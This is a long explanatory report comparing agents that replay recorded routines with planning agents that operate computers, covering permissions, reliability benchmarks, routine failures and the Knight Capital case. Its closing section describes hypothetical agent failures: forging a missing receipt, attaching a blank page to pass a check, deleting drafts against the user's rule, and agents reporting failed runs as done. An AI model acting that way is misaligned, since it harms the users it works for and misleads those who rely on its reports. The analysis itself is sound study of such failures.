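In the same study, the developers gave skills written by GPT-5.5 to both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. GPT-5.5 scored 85.27 with the skills and Qwen scored 36.66, a gap of about 49 points. Without any skills, the gap was about 50. Much of the gap probably reflects Qwen's weaker basic ability to operate a screen. Still, if the skills had determined what the agents did, the gap should have been much smaller with them.

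In *Instruction Agent* (2025), Li, Hultquist and colleagues at Microsoft turned a single demonstration into step-by-step instructions for their agent to follow strictly. One component checked the outcome of each action, and another helped the agent recover from interruptions such as pop-up windows. The agent completed 60% of a set of tasks that all the leading agents of the time had failed. *ALLOY*, also from 2025, turned demonstrations on the web into workflows that users could see and edit. In a study with 12 participants, it captured their intentions and preferred procedures better than written prompts or workflows built by hand.

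These measures of task success and fit with what users wanted are not evidence of confinement. UI-Mate's scoring program, for example, inspects the state of the computer at the end of a run. If an agent filed April's expenses correctly but deleted an old draft along the way, a program that checked only for April's report would give it full marks. An agent can also succeed more often by doing more things that nobody recorded. UI-Mate succeeds partly by supplying actions that the demonstration left out. On the 33 office tasks, its runs averaged 216 steps with a demonstration and 173 without one, because agents without a demonstration often stopped too early.

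To test whether a recorded skill confines an agent, a tester would need to list the permitted actions before the runs, arrange a surprise in some of them, and count all the runs in which the agent departed from the list. Guidance would probably confine the agent fairly well in ordinary runs. If the recording shows where the expense form is, the agent has little reason to search the employee's email. Guidance might not confine the agent in the rare run that gives the model an apparently good reason to depart from the procedure.

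### Three places for a limit

Suppose that in April, just after the expense site opens, a dialog appears that wasn't there in March. It reads "Delete duplicate reports?" and has two buttons, Delete and Cancel. The site has flagged two older reports with the same total, but they cover different trips, and deleting either would destroy a record the employee needs. What happens next depends on whether the agent is limited by its instructions, its permissions or the executor.

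The employee can add a rule to the skill's instructions, such as "Never delete anything. If an unexpected dialog appears, stop and ask me." Tom's Guide recommends similar rules, such as having the agent show each new filename before it moves any files. These rules take a minute to write and can cover situations that nobody has thought of. A good model will probably obey the employee's rule.

The weakness is that the model both follows the rule and interprets it. It might decide that deleting duplicates is part of filing a tidy report, or lose track of the rule during a long run. If the skill doesn't mention deletion, only the model's general training can prevent it. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as deleting files, but warns that it may occasionally act outside these boundaries. UI-Mate and Instruction Agent, described above, are also both meant to get past pop-ups,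 which is helpful when the pop-up is an advertisement but dangerous when accepting it would delete something.

Permissions can confine the agent through software outside the model that refuses certain actions, however good the model's reasons seem. How much this helps depends on how specific the permissions are. Claude asks before it uses each application, but the employee has already approved the browser, so this permission would not stop a click on Delete in the website's dialog. OpenAI lets administrators disable recording and screen control together with one switch, which would prevent both the deletion and the expense report.

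Since May, Anthropic's Enterprise plans have offered finer control by letting administrators choose which tools on a connector each group of employees may use. If the connector for the expense system had separate tools for creating, submitting and deleting reports, an administrator could withhold the delete tool. Better still, the expense system itself could deny the employee's account the right to delete reports, so that the agent would only get an error message if it clicked Delete.

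Permissions have to cover every route to an action. If an administrator blocks deletion in the connector but the agent can also use a browser in which the employee is signed in, the agent can still click Delete there. Anthropic describes a similar but smaller gap, in which a link that Claude clicks in an email program may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. In the Work2Skill tests on office tasks, the agents could type commands as well as click. Someone who chose permissions by watching the demonstrations might not have thought to restrict the command line.

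Permissions also apply regardless of purpose. An employee who sometimes needs to discard useless drafts must have the right to delete drafts, and the same right allows them to delete a draft report that someone needs.

An executor like GPA has no step for answering this dialog, so it stops when it can't find its next target. No report is lost, but April's expenses remain unfiled until the employee comes back. The executor would also stop if the dialog merely asked the employee to rate the website.

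Even this limit applies only to the program's actions, not their results. If the next recorded step is to press Enter, and the program doesn't check which window is active, the dialog will receive the keystroke. On many systems, Enter activates the default button, which could be Delete. A replay that falls back on remembered positions, as AppAgent-Claw can, might click Delete because the button is where "New report" was during recording. SimDrive lets its user choose whether a replay should halt, warn or continue regardless when it detects drift, and only halting is clearly safe here.

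Of the three, only the executor limits the agent to what was recorded. With OpenAI's and Anthropic's features, the recording influences what the agent is likely to do, but its permissions set the limits.

### Questions for a buyer or auditor

Vendors use "record", "replay", "workflow" and "skill" for both kinds of product, so the name on the box is of little help. These questions should be more revealing:

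- Does a program carry out the saved steps, or does a model read them and choose its actions? There is a simple test for this. Remove one step from the saved file, such as choosing the expense category, and run it on a test account. An executor will leave the category blank or stop. If the report arrives with a sensible category, something other than the file chose it.
- Which tools can the product use during a run, including any that the demonstration did not involve? The answer should come from the product's configuration, because the skill file doesn't settle it.
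- What happens when a dialog appears that nobody recorded? For an executor, the code and the drift setting provide most of the answer. For a planning agent, the vendor can only offer test runs, and it takes about 300 independent runs without a wrong click to show with reasonable confidence that the true error rate is below 1%.
- If an administrator blocks an action in one tool, can the agent do the same thing with another?
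- Who can connect new tools after someone has approved a skill, and does anybody then review the skill again?
- Can employees export the skill to another product? If so, an auditor who has approved it in one place has learned little about what an agent might do with it elsewhere.

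## How predictable is each kind of agent?

Even within firm limits, an agent may behave differently from one run to the next. "Predictable" can mean that an agent takes the same steps each time, that it gets the same outcome each time, or that a person could have foreseen the outcome. An agent can have one of these properties without the others.

Routines are best at repeating the same steps, but that doesn't guarantee a correct result. *PreAct* (2026) describes an agent that saves programs for computer tasks and replays them when a task comes up again. With the system's verification gate switched off, one spreadsheet program ran to the end but scored zero in all five repetitions. Two other programs failed the same way, one in four of five repetitions and the other in two, so even the replay varied a little.

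A planning agent can reach the same outcome by different routes. It may open the expense site first in April and the card statement first in May, and file a correct report both times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), a Princeton study of 15 models, found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. This variation might bother an auditor who has to approve the procedure, though it won't bother an employee who only wants the report filed.

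A person can sometimes foresee an agent's failures as easily as its successes. If an agent always fails on receipts in Japanese, an employee can file those by hand. An agent that fails on one report in ten with no visible pattern is harder to plan around, even if it fails less often overall.

### Counting repeated successes

Two measures describe repeated runs of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Benchmarks average both over their tasks. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try five times and keep the version that works. Pass^k is the better guide for most office work, such as sending expense reports to a manager, because the result of every run gets used.

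If a task succeeded in c of n test runs, the usual estimates are

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. With eight successes in ten runs, three runs drawn at random all succeed in 56 of 120 cases, or 47%. At least one of the three always succeeds, because there are only two failures to draw.

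Errors also compound within a run, as the Gemini agent's seemed to in the GPA trial's harder jobs, which took about 27 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, completes 27 steps 76% of the time (0.99²⁷). At 99.9% per step, it completes them 97% of the time, so a small improvement per step can cut failures from about one run in four to about one in 37.

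Raising the average success rate to the power k usually gives the wrong value for pass^k. Suppose an agent handles equal numbers of domestic and foreign expense reports, and files the domestic ones correctly every time and the foreign ones 40% of the time. Its average is 70%, and 70% cubed is 34%, but its pass^3 is the average of 100% and 6.4%, which is 53%. An agent with a 70% success rate on both kinds of report would have the same average but a pass^3 of 34%. For a given average, a higher pass^k means that the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks.

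An agent's average score can also stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time.

### The OSWorld reliability study

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated runs by screen-operating agents. It examines why an agent that has succeeded at a task may fail when it tries again. The study used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs and websites, where a script scores each run.

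One study's main result comes from Agent S3, an agent system running on GPT-5, which attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%. On the difference, about 42% of tasks, it could succeed but did not do so reliably.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent. It succeeded in 70.2% of single runs and solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, it would have solved about 35% of tasks in all three runs, so most of its failures came from tasks it failed repeatedly.

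The researchers then changed one thing at a time. These are the shares of tasks that each model solved in all three runs:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
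| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, after refining the plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The cosmetic changes didn't alter what the agent needed to do, but with Claude, 20 more tasks lost a perfect record than gained one. GPT-5 had a net loss of ten, which could be chance, and Kimi hardly changed. Dark mode also broke AppAgent-Claw's picture matching, so a change of appearance can disrupt both kinds of system.

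The researchers tested fixed plans on three small open models. They first removed the randomness in how each model chooses its words, then also had the model write one plan per task and reuse it in every run. Qwen's pass^3 fell from 22.2% to 16.6% without the randomness and returned to 21.9% with the fixed plan. OpenCUA's rose from 12.5% to 18.0% and then to 18.8%. UI-TARS's rose from 15.2% to 20.5%, then fell to 16.9% with the fixed plan. Fixing the plan therefore helped little and inconsistently. The researchers didn't run this test on the larger models, which might respond differently.

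Clarifying the task helped more. When the researchers rewrote each instruction to spell out what counted as success, all three larger models improved, though Kimi only slightly. Specific feedback after a failed attempt helped further. Both the clarifications and the feedback drew on the benchmark's own scoring information, an advantage few users could match. Some of the gain probably came from telling the agent what the scoring script would accept, which isn't always the only reasonable reading of the task.

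With plans drawn from earlier runs, GPT-5 improved twice and Kimi once, but Claude got worse and only partly recovered. The researchers suspect that Claude's decline came from its tendency to write code, since code can change files without a visible effect on the screen, and their tool for reviewing past runs would have missed those changes.

### What this implies for skills

A skill for expense reports contains a plan, such as opening the site and starting a new report. It can also contain clarifications: train tickets go under "Rail", the total must equal the sum of the receipts, and the job is finished when the status is "Submitted". The OSWorld results suggest that the clarifications improve repeatability more than the order of the steps does. A single recording tends to show the steps clearly but not the reasons for them, so a user with ten minutes to improve a drafted skill should probably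 use them to describe a correct result.

However, the fixed-plan test is weak evidence against skills. Each model wrote an untested plan from the instruction and the opening screenshot, whereas a demonstration comes from a person who has completed the job. Plans drawn from earlier runs are more like demonstrations, and they helped two of the three models.

An agent may still skip a step that its skill lists. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on aircraft emergency procedures, with three runs per task. In 30.6% of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from failed runs were ones the same model performed in another run of the same task. A software-enforced check after each important step would catch such omissions more reliably than another instruction.

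### How fast is the gap closing?

The models in the April study are no longer the best available. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the original OSWorld. That score is an average, but other benchmarks give better evidence of repeatability.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. A run passed only if it left the company's records in exactly the right state.

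| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The share of these tasks that OpenAI's models solved every time rose from 9% to 46% in about a year. For Anthropic's models, it rose from 14% to 48% in less time. Average success for OpenAI's models rose much more slowly, by only 12 percentage points. Progress wasn't steady, since GPT-5.4 solved 128 tasks every time and the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 82.

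Some of the new consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks in all 20 runs, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.2. Kimi-K3 had almost the same average as GPT-6 Astra and solved far more tasks at least once, but the number it solved in every run was less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's. A company that can test several attempts and discard the bad ones might prefer Kimi-K3, while one that lets the agent issue refunds directly should prefer GPT-6 Astra. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found a similar difference in programming, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only nine every time, while GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 every time.

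The gap can also widen as a model improves. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day among colleagues, three times per task. GPT-6 Astra solved 40% of tasks in all three runs and 21% in only one or two. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 50% in all three and 34% in only one or two. On many tasks that the older model always failed, the newer one succeeded in some runs but not all. One such task was to rearrange a television schedule. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything right in one run, but in the other two it offered an advertiser a slot that the sales manager hadn't approved.

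The researchers made these tasks difficult by keeping only those that at least one of four models had failed. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the leading models scored 98% on 52 simpler tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using screenshots, clicks and keystrokes to operate the programs. Monthly expense reports are probably closer to these tasks than to work that involves office politics. For such work, the case for a taught routine now depends less on the agent's average success than on how much harm a rare failure would do.

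The Princeton results are less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and almost none on open-ended research questions. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate the jump in Li and colleagues' results. The Princeton overall score is also an average that includes robustness to faults and rewording, which already exceeds 0.9 for 12 of the 15 agents and so has little room to rise. Repeatability is still probably improving faster on structured than on open-ended work.

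Scoring mistakes add some uncertainty to all these figures. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. One mistaken failure among 20 runs can remove a task from the "all 20" column but barely changes the average.

### Foreseeing which runs will fail

People who have read a routine's steps can predict what it will do on any screen they think of. A planning agent has no preset steps to read, so people need some other sign of trouble.

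One candidate is the agent's own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how likely they were to have succeeded, then measured the calibration and discrimination of the ratings. Ratings are well calibrated if, for example, tasks rated 80% succeed 80% of the time, and they discriminate well if successes get higher ratings than failures. An agent that rates every expense report at 80% and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which reports to check.

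Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved consistently. The most accurate agent on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gets 80.0% of tasks right, but its discrimination score is 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These ratings also come after the run, when the manager may already have a faulty report. GPA's confidence score does come before each click, but it covers only the target's location.

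The agent's closing message is not a reliable sign of success either. Artificial Analysis found that agents that misread a value on the screen usually still reported the work as done. In Li and colleagues' tests, 81% of failed runs had changed some record and then ended normally.

The agent's record on the same job may be a better guide. When an agent fails on the same tasks each time, ten trial runs on a test account will expose most of those failures. Ten runs are too few to catch occasional failures, because an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

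### A trial over months of real drift

Few trials compare executors with current planning agents on the same tasks, and none of the trials above tested both over weeks of real drift. The GPA trial left the screens unchanged. The OSWorld study changed them but included no executor, so it did not test its claim that fixed programs are reliable under stable conditions and brittle otherwise.

Repeating a job 20 times in one afternoon can reveal an agent's random mistakes but almost none of the changes that break routines over time. Suppose an expense job runs weekly. Each week, a planning agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake, and a working routine has a 2% chance of meeting a change that breaks it. Both have a 35% chance of a flawless year (0.98⁵²). But the agent's mistake spoils one report, while the broken routine fails every week until someone repairs it. That may take a day if the routine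 stops with an error message, or months if it keeps filing wrong reports.

A fair trial would run an executor, an agent with a skill and an agent with only a goal on the same live jobs for several months, recording each run as correct, stopped or silently wrong. It would also need many websites and programs, because a redesign of one expense site might break a hundred routines on the same day, and those failures would be evidence about only one redesign.

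## How do taught routines go wrong?

A taught routine can fail because the recording was too literal, because the software drew the wrong rule from it, because something changed afterwards, or because the routine ran when it shouldn't have. Speed makes all of these worse, since a machine can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Each kind of failure can end in a visible stop or a silent error:

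| Cause | The expense routine stops | The expense routine makes a silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Too literal a recording | It looks for "taxi-march.pdf", which is no longer in the folder | It enters March's amounts beside April's receipts |
| Wrong generalisation | It has learned to pick files with "March" in the name, and finds none | It has learned to upload every PDF in the folder, including a private dinner bill |
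| Drift | A redesign renames the Submit button, and the executor can't find it | The company raises its mileage rate, and the routine keeps entering the old one |
| Wrong situation | The employee has already filed April's report by hand, and the site rejects a second one | The site accepts the second report, and the company pays twice |
| Repetition at speed | A faulty loop resubmits one receipt until the site locks the account | The site accepts every copy |

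In most of these examples, the routine stops because of something outside it, such as a missing file or a site that rejects duplicates. On a site with looser checks, the same fault would raise no error. Anyone who wants a routine to stop reliably has to add checks to it.

### From too literal to too general

In the introduction to *Watch What I Do*, Cypher complained that macro recorders are "too literal". They replay keystrokes and clicks, but people usually want to repeat something more abstract. In one of Cypher's examples, a macro selects spreadsheet cells A1 to A15, which hold this month's sales for each employee. When a new employee joins the department, the list grows to A16, and the macro leaves out the last row. In another example, a user records dragging the document "May Advertisement" to a backup disk. By the replay, the icons have moved, and the same drag puts "Phone Numbers"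 into the "Price List" folder. Neither macro produces an error message, because selecting 15 cells and moving a file are valid actions.

Cypher's remedy was software that generalises, for instance by selecting all the rows before the one marked "Total". This fixes the problem of the new employee, but if someone later inserts a row of subtotals above "Total", the routine will count some of the sales twice.

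Familiar, a Macintosh system that Paynter and Witten built, shows how easily software can pick a wrong rule. A user wanted to sort word-processor documents into one folder and spreadsheets into another. After three files, Familiar predicted a seven-step cycle that would create a new folder called "spreadsheets" for every file, and the user rejected it. The next prediction was right for the fourth file but would have put the fifth, a word-processor document, among the spreadsheets. After one more example, Familiar chose the folder by file type. The user then asked for 1,000 repetitions, and Familiar stopped after 135 because no files were left.

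The user caught both mistakes because Familiar displayed each prediction before acting on it. If the routine had run unattended, it would have misplaced the document without alerting anyone.

### Lau's explanation of why these systems failed

By 2008, researchers had published many systems for programming by demonstration (PBD), but almost nobody used them. In *Why PBD Systems Fail* (2008; later version in *AI Magazine*, winter 2009), Lau argued that accurate learning was not enough and that poor usability was one of the main barriers to adoption. The argument drew on three systems that Lau had helped to develop.

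The three systems failed in different ways. In SMARTedit, the text editor that used version spaces, a single mistaken example could rule out every program under consideration. The software then made no predictions, and the user had to start again. At least it stopped instead of acting on the mistake, though this must have baffled anyone who didn't know how the algorithm worked.

CoScripter, which automated tasks on the web, was more dangerous. It stored each script as a list of steps in ordinary English and used rules of thumb to work out what each step meant. One wrong guess in the middle usually made the rest of the script go wrong, but CoScripter still reported success. Few users watched closely enough to notice. With an expense report, the user would see a success message even though the report was missing or wrong.

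The third system, Sheepdog, learned to repair the network settings of Windows computers by analysing records of experts at work. Early versions failed if an instant message popped up during a repair. The learned procedure was a statistical model that nobody could read, so the only way to find out what it would do was to run it. System administrators worried that a procedure they had sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk, and Lau pointed out that 99% accuracy is little comfort if the other 1% can be destructive.

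Lau advised detecting failures, making the system easy to correct, showing users a procedure they can understand, letting them automate only part of a task, and considering whether the automation is worth the effort. Several CoScripter users had complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the job by hand. The advice was based on user studies and informal feedback, and Lau gave no failure rates, so the paper is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how common they are.

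The systems of 2026 have fixed some of these faults. Users of OpenAI's feature and of GPA can fix a small mistake by correcting the steps instead of recording new examples. Language models help pick out the parameters, so a routine is less likely to retype March's amounts. GPA should also be able to handle Cypher's rearranged icons.

Newer systems have only partly fixed the false reports of success seen in CoScripter. GPA doesn't confirm that its last click worked, and AppAgent-Claw handled dark mode mainly by clicking remembered positions. Pop-ups still stop an executor like GPA. Systems have made the least progress on the ambiguity of a single demonstration, because better screen recognition doesn't reveal why the clerk chose Cedar's invoice. Follow-up questions and narration help, but only with the ambiguities that the software or the user notices.

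### A sound routine can still do the wrong thing

A routine with the right steps can fail because its surroundings have changed. If the screen looks different, a careful executor will often stop because it can't find its target. Changes in meaning are harder to catch. When a company raises its mileage rate, the expense form may look the same as before, so picture matching won't reveal that the routine is entering the wrong amount. A check against the current rate would catch the error, but the person who taught the routine would have to expect the rate to change in order to include one.

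A taught routine can go wrong when only the user's situation has changed. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that lets people link apps and devices with simple rules. One published rule uploads every new photo on a phone to the photo-sharing site Flickr. The researchers imagine a user who sets it up for a road trip, forgets about it, and later photographs a passport. The rule uploads that photo too, making it public.

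The usual defence is a condition that must hold before the routine acts. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) lists missing conditions among the faults in home automations. The expense routine, for example, should run only if nobody has already filed a report for the month. It could not have learned this from March's demonstration, because nobody had filed a March report yet. People normally demonstrate a task when it is the right thing to do, so their recordings contain few clues about when not to do it.

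### Compounding error in learned policies

Some systems use demonstrations to train a model instead of storing a procedure. The model, called a learned policy, is trained to choose the action the teacher would have taken in whatever state it encounters. Robots and self-driving cars often use learned policies. These policies suffer from compounding error, in which one mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

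Suppose developers have trained a policy on many correctly filed expense reports, and it selects "Meals" instead of "Travel" for a taxi receipt:

1. The site opens a form that asks for the names of the dinner guests.
2. The teachers never made this mistake, so the training examples don't include that form or any way of leaving it.
3. The policy's low error rate applies only to screens like the ones the teachers saw, so it is no longer a guide to how well the policy will do.
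4. The policy may enter the taxi driver as a guest, which leads to another screen that no teacher ever saw.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the average probability that the policy departs from the teacher's choice in a state the teacher would reach. Each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the teacher's, then

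J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The probability that the policy makes a mistake somewhere in the task is at most Tε, the sum of the error probabilities at each step. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, and every step from then on has a loss of 1. There are at most T such steps, so the expected extra loss is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

With an error rate of 1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 4 in a 20-step task and 16 in a 40-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the extra cost it allows. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra costs would be 0.2 and 0.4. The bound describes the worst case, and a policy that can sometimes recover from a mistake will do better.

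A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the policy attempt the task and has the teacher give the correct action for each state it reaches. The developers add these corrections to the training examples, retrain the policy and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the examples may well include the guest form and the instruction to go back. Leaving out a small constant, the bound becomes

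J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, and u is the most a single mistake can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. If u is 3 and the error rate is again 1%, the extra cost is at most about 0.6 for 20 steps and 1.2 for 40, so this limit grows in proportion to the length of the task.

The growth stays roughly linear only if mistakes are fairly easy to undo. A mistake that ruins the rest of the task can make u as large as T, which brings back the T² growth. DAgger also takes much more of the teacher's time than a single recording. Lau found that users were rarely willing to give a system more than a handful of examples, so few would probably want to correct a policy's choices on dozens of unfamiliar screens.

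Both bounds apply only to learned policies. A literal macro doesn't choose its actions according to the state, so it has no error rate of this kind. If its third click opens the wrong window, it makes the fourth click there anyway. The result can resemble compounding error, but DAgger would not help because there is no policy to retrain. The macro needs a check that the right window is open before the fourth click.

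### What ordinary users get wrong

The best evidence on how often ordinary users make faulty routines comes from if-then rules and spreadsheets. People build these by choosing from menus or typing formulas, so the error rates may not apply to recorded demonstrations.

Surbatovich and colleagues analysed 19,323 unique rules that IFTTT users had published. They labelled each trigger and action by who could observe it and who could cause it. A rule had a secrecy violation if it could reveal information to more people than before, for example by posting private photos publicly. It had an integrity violation if outsiders could control something that only the user should control. One such rule changes a phone's wallpaper to the most popular photo on a Reddit forum, so the forum's members choose the wallpaper.

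By this standard, 49.9% of the rules were potentially unsafe, and 37.0% were unsafe under every plausible labelling. Rules could also trigger each other. For example, one rule saved any Facebook photo that someone tagged the user in to an album on their phone, and another posted new photos from that album publicly on Flickr. Each rule might seem reasonable by itself, but together they would let other people publish photos on the user's Flickr account. In simulations, users with 30 or more rules had at least one such chain on average.

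However, the 50% figure greatly overstates the danger. The most common integrity violation involved sources such as weather reports and major newspapers, which are unlikely to be used to attack anyone's phone. A follow-up paper, *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020), examined 732 applets, as IFTTT now calls its rules, from 28 people who had installed them. An automated analysis flagged 57% of the rules. After considering what each rule was for and who could see the results, the researchers judged that just over 3% of all the rules could cause harm by revealing secrets and that 8.6% posed serious integrity risks.

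Even these lower figures are rough. Many of the rules in the 8.6% started automations in other services, which the researchers couldn't inspect, so some may have been harmless. But 27 of the 28 participants were men, and all came from online forums for home-automation enthusiasts, who may make fewer mistakes than most people. Two participants had rules that mentioned turning on a waffle iron and "cat heaters", either of which could start a fire if turned on at the wrong moment.

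Both studies looked at the risks of rules that work as written, but rules can also contain bugs. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) asked 153 people to read a series of rules and predict what each rule would do. Half of the rules had one of ten types of bug, and most of these types made the predictions less accurate. This is a serious problem for taught routines, because one of their main advantages is that a person can read the steps before approving them. The experiment suggests that this check is less reliable when the steps contain a bug.

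Even when people notice that a routine has gone wrong, they may be unable to fix it. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), 30 people spent a total of 84 hours repairing faulty rules in a simulated smart home. In one example, rules for keeping a room bright sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep. Participants often couldn't fix the rules without special tools, but they did better with software that suggested repairs based on what should or shouldn't have happened in the past.

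Zhang and colleagues distinguish between automations that act when they shouldn't and those that fail to act when they should. The second kind is easy to overlook. For example, an expense routine triggered by an email with a certain subject line won't start if the sender changes that line. Nobody sees a wrong report or an error message, so the employee may not find out until the payment fails to arrive.

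Most spreadsheet errors are also silent, since a wrong formula usually produces a number that looks much like a right one. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) combined several audits of spreadsheets in actual use and found errors in 88% of 113 spreadsheets. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) examined 50 spreadsheets and found errors in roughly 1% to 2% of formula cells, depending on what counted as an error.

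The two results are consistent, because small error rates add up over many formulas, much as they do over the steps of an agent's run. If each formula independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas has an 87% chance of at least one error.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

On 1 August 2012, an old piece of software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained how in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

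Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg would now keep sending orders indefinitely if something switched it on.

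In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but the setting started Power Peg on the eighth.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares. The final loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

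Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, one of its trading desks was still using the test data on Monday to produce price quotes, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The quoting software was doing its usual job in the wrong situation. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not broadly review whether others could also send erroneous orders. After the 2012 losses, it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC's announcement.

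Professional developers wrote SMARS rather than teaching it by demonstration, so the case provides no evidence about how often user-taught routines fail or how well software generalises from a recording. A routine that clicks through a website would also be far slower than SMARS. At GPA's average of about 34 seconds per task, it could complete about 80 tasks in 45 minutes, though 80 wrong payments would still be a serious problem for most offices.

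The case shows that fixed steps can become dangerous without anyone editing them. Power Peg's trading instructions had not changed, but a change elsewhere had removed the check that stopped it. Similarly, an expense routine that stops when the site displays "No receipts remaining" could fail to stop if an update removes that message. An unused routine can also cause harm if something can still start it, so deleting it is safer than leaving it switched off.

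The SEC criticized Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a control could have detected that 212 orders had become millions without any information about Power Peg. A similar check could halt an expense routine before it submits more than one report a month or claims more than the total on the card statement.

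## How do planning agents go wrong?

A planning agent works in a loop. It observes the screen or the output of its last command, a model chooses the next action, and software carries it out. The loop repeats until the model marks the job as done or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. Unlike an executor, which halts when it can't perform its next recorded step, a planning agent has no recorded steps, so when a page won't load or a file is missing, the model tries to find another way to do the job.

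The freedom that lets an agent work around a missing file also lets it choose a harmful workaround. If an agent preparing an expense report can't find April's taxi receipt, it could ask the taxi company for a copy or forge one in an image editor. Either would let it finish the report. It will avoid the forgery only if its training, instructions or permissions discourage or prevent it, and nobody can list every harmful method in advance.

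Four kinds of failure are worth separating because they call for different remedies:

| Failure | What happens | April's expense report |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | The agent pursues something the user didn't mean | It claims every charge on the card, including private ones |
| Harmful improvisation | The agent meets an obstacle and gets past it in a way that does damage | It forges the missing receipt |
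| Gaming the success measure | The agent satisfies the test of success without doing the job | It attaches a blank page because the site only checks for an attachment |
| Loss of a constraint | The agent stops following a rule it was given earlier | It deletes old drafts an hour after the employee told it not to |

One run can contain several of these failures. For example, the forged receipt would also count as gaming if the agent made it mainly to pass the site's check.

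### Misread goals and gamed measures

Misreading a goal is probably the most common of these failures. Unclear requests are one cause, which is why clearer instructions made agents more consistent in the OSWorld study. Taught routines have a similar problem when software infers the wrong rule from a demonstration. But the routine repeats the same mistake until someone finds and corrects the rule, while an agent can misread the same request in a new way the next time.

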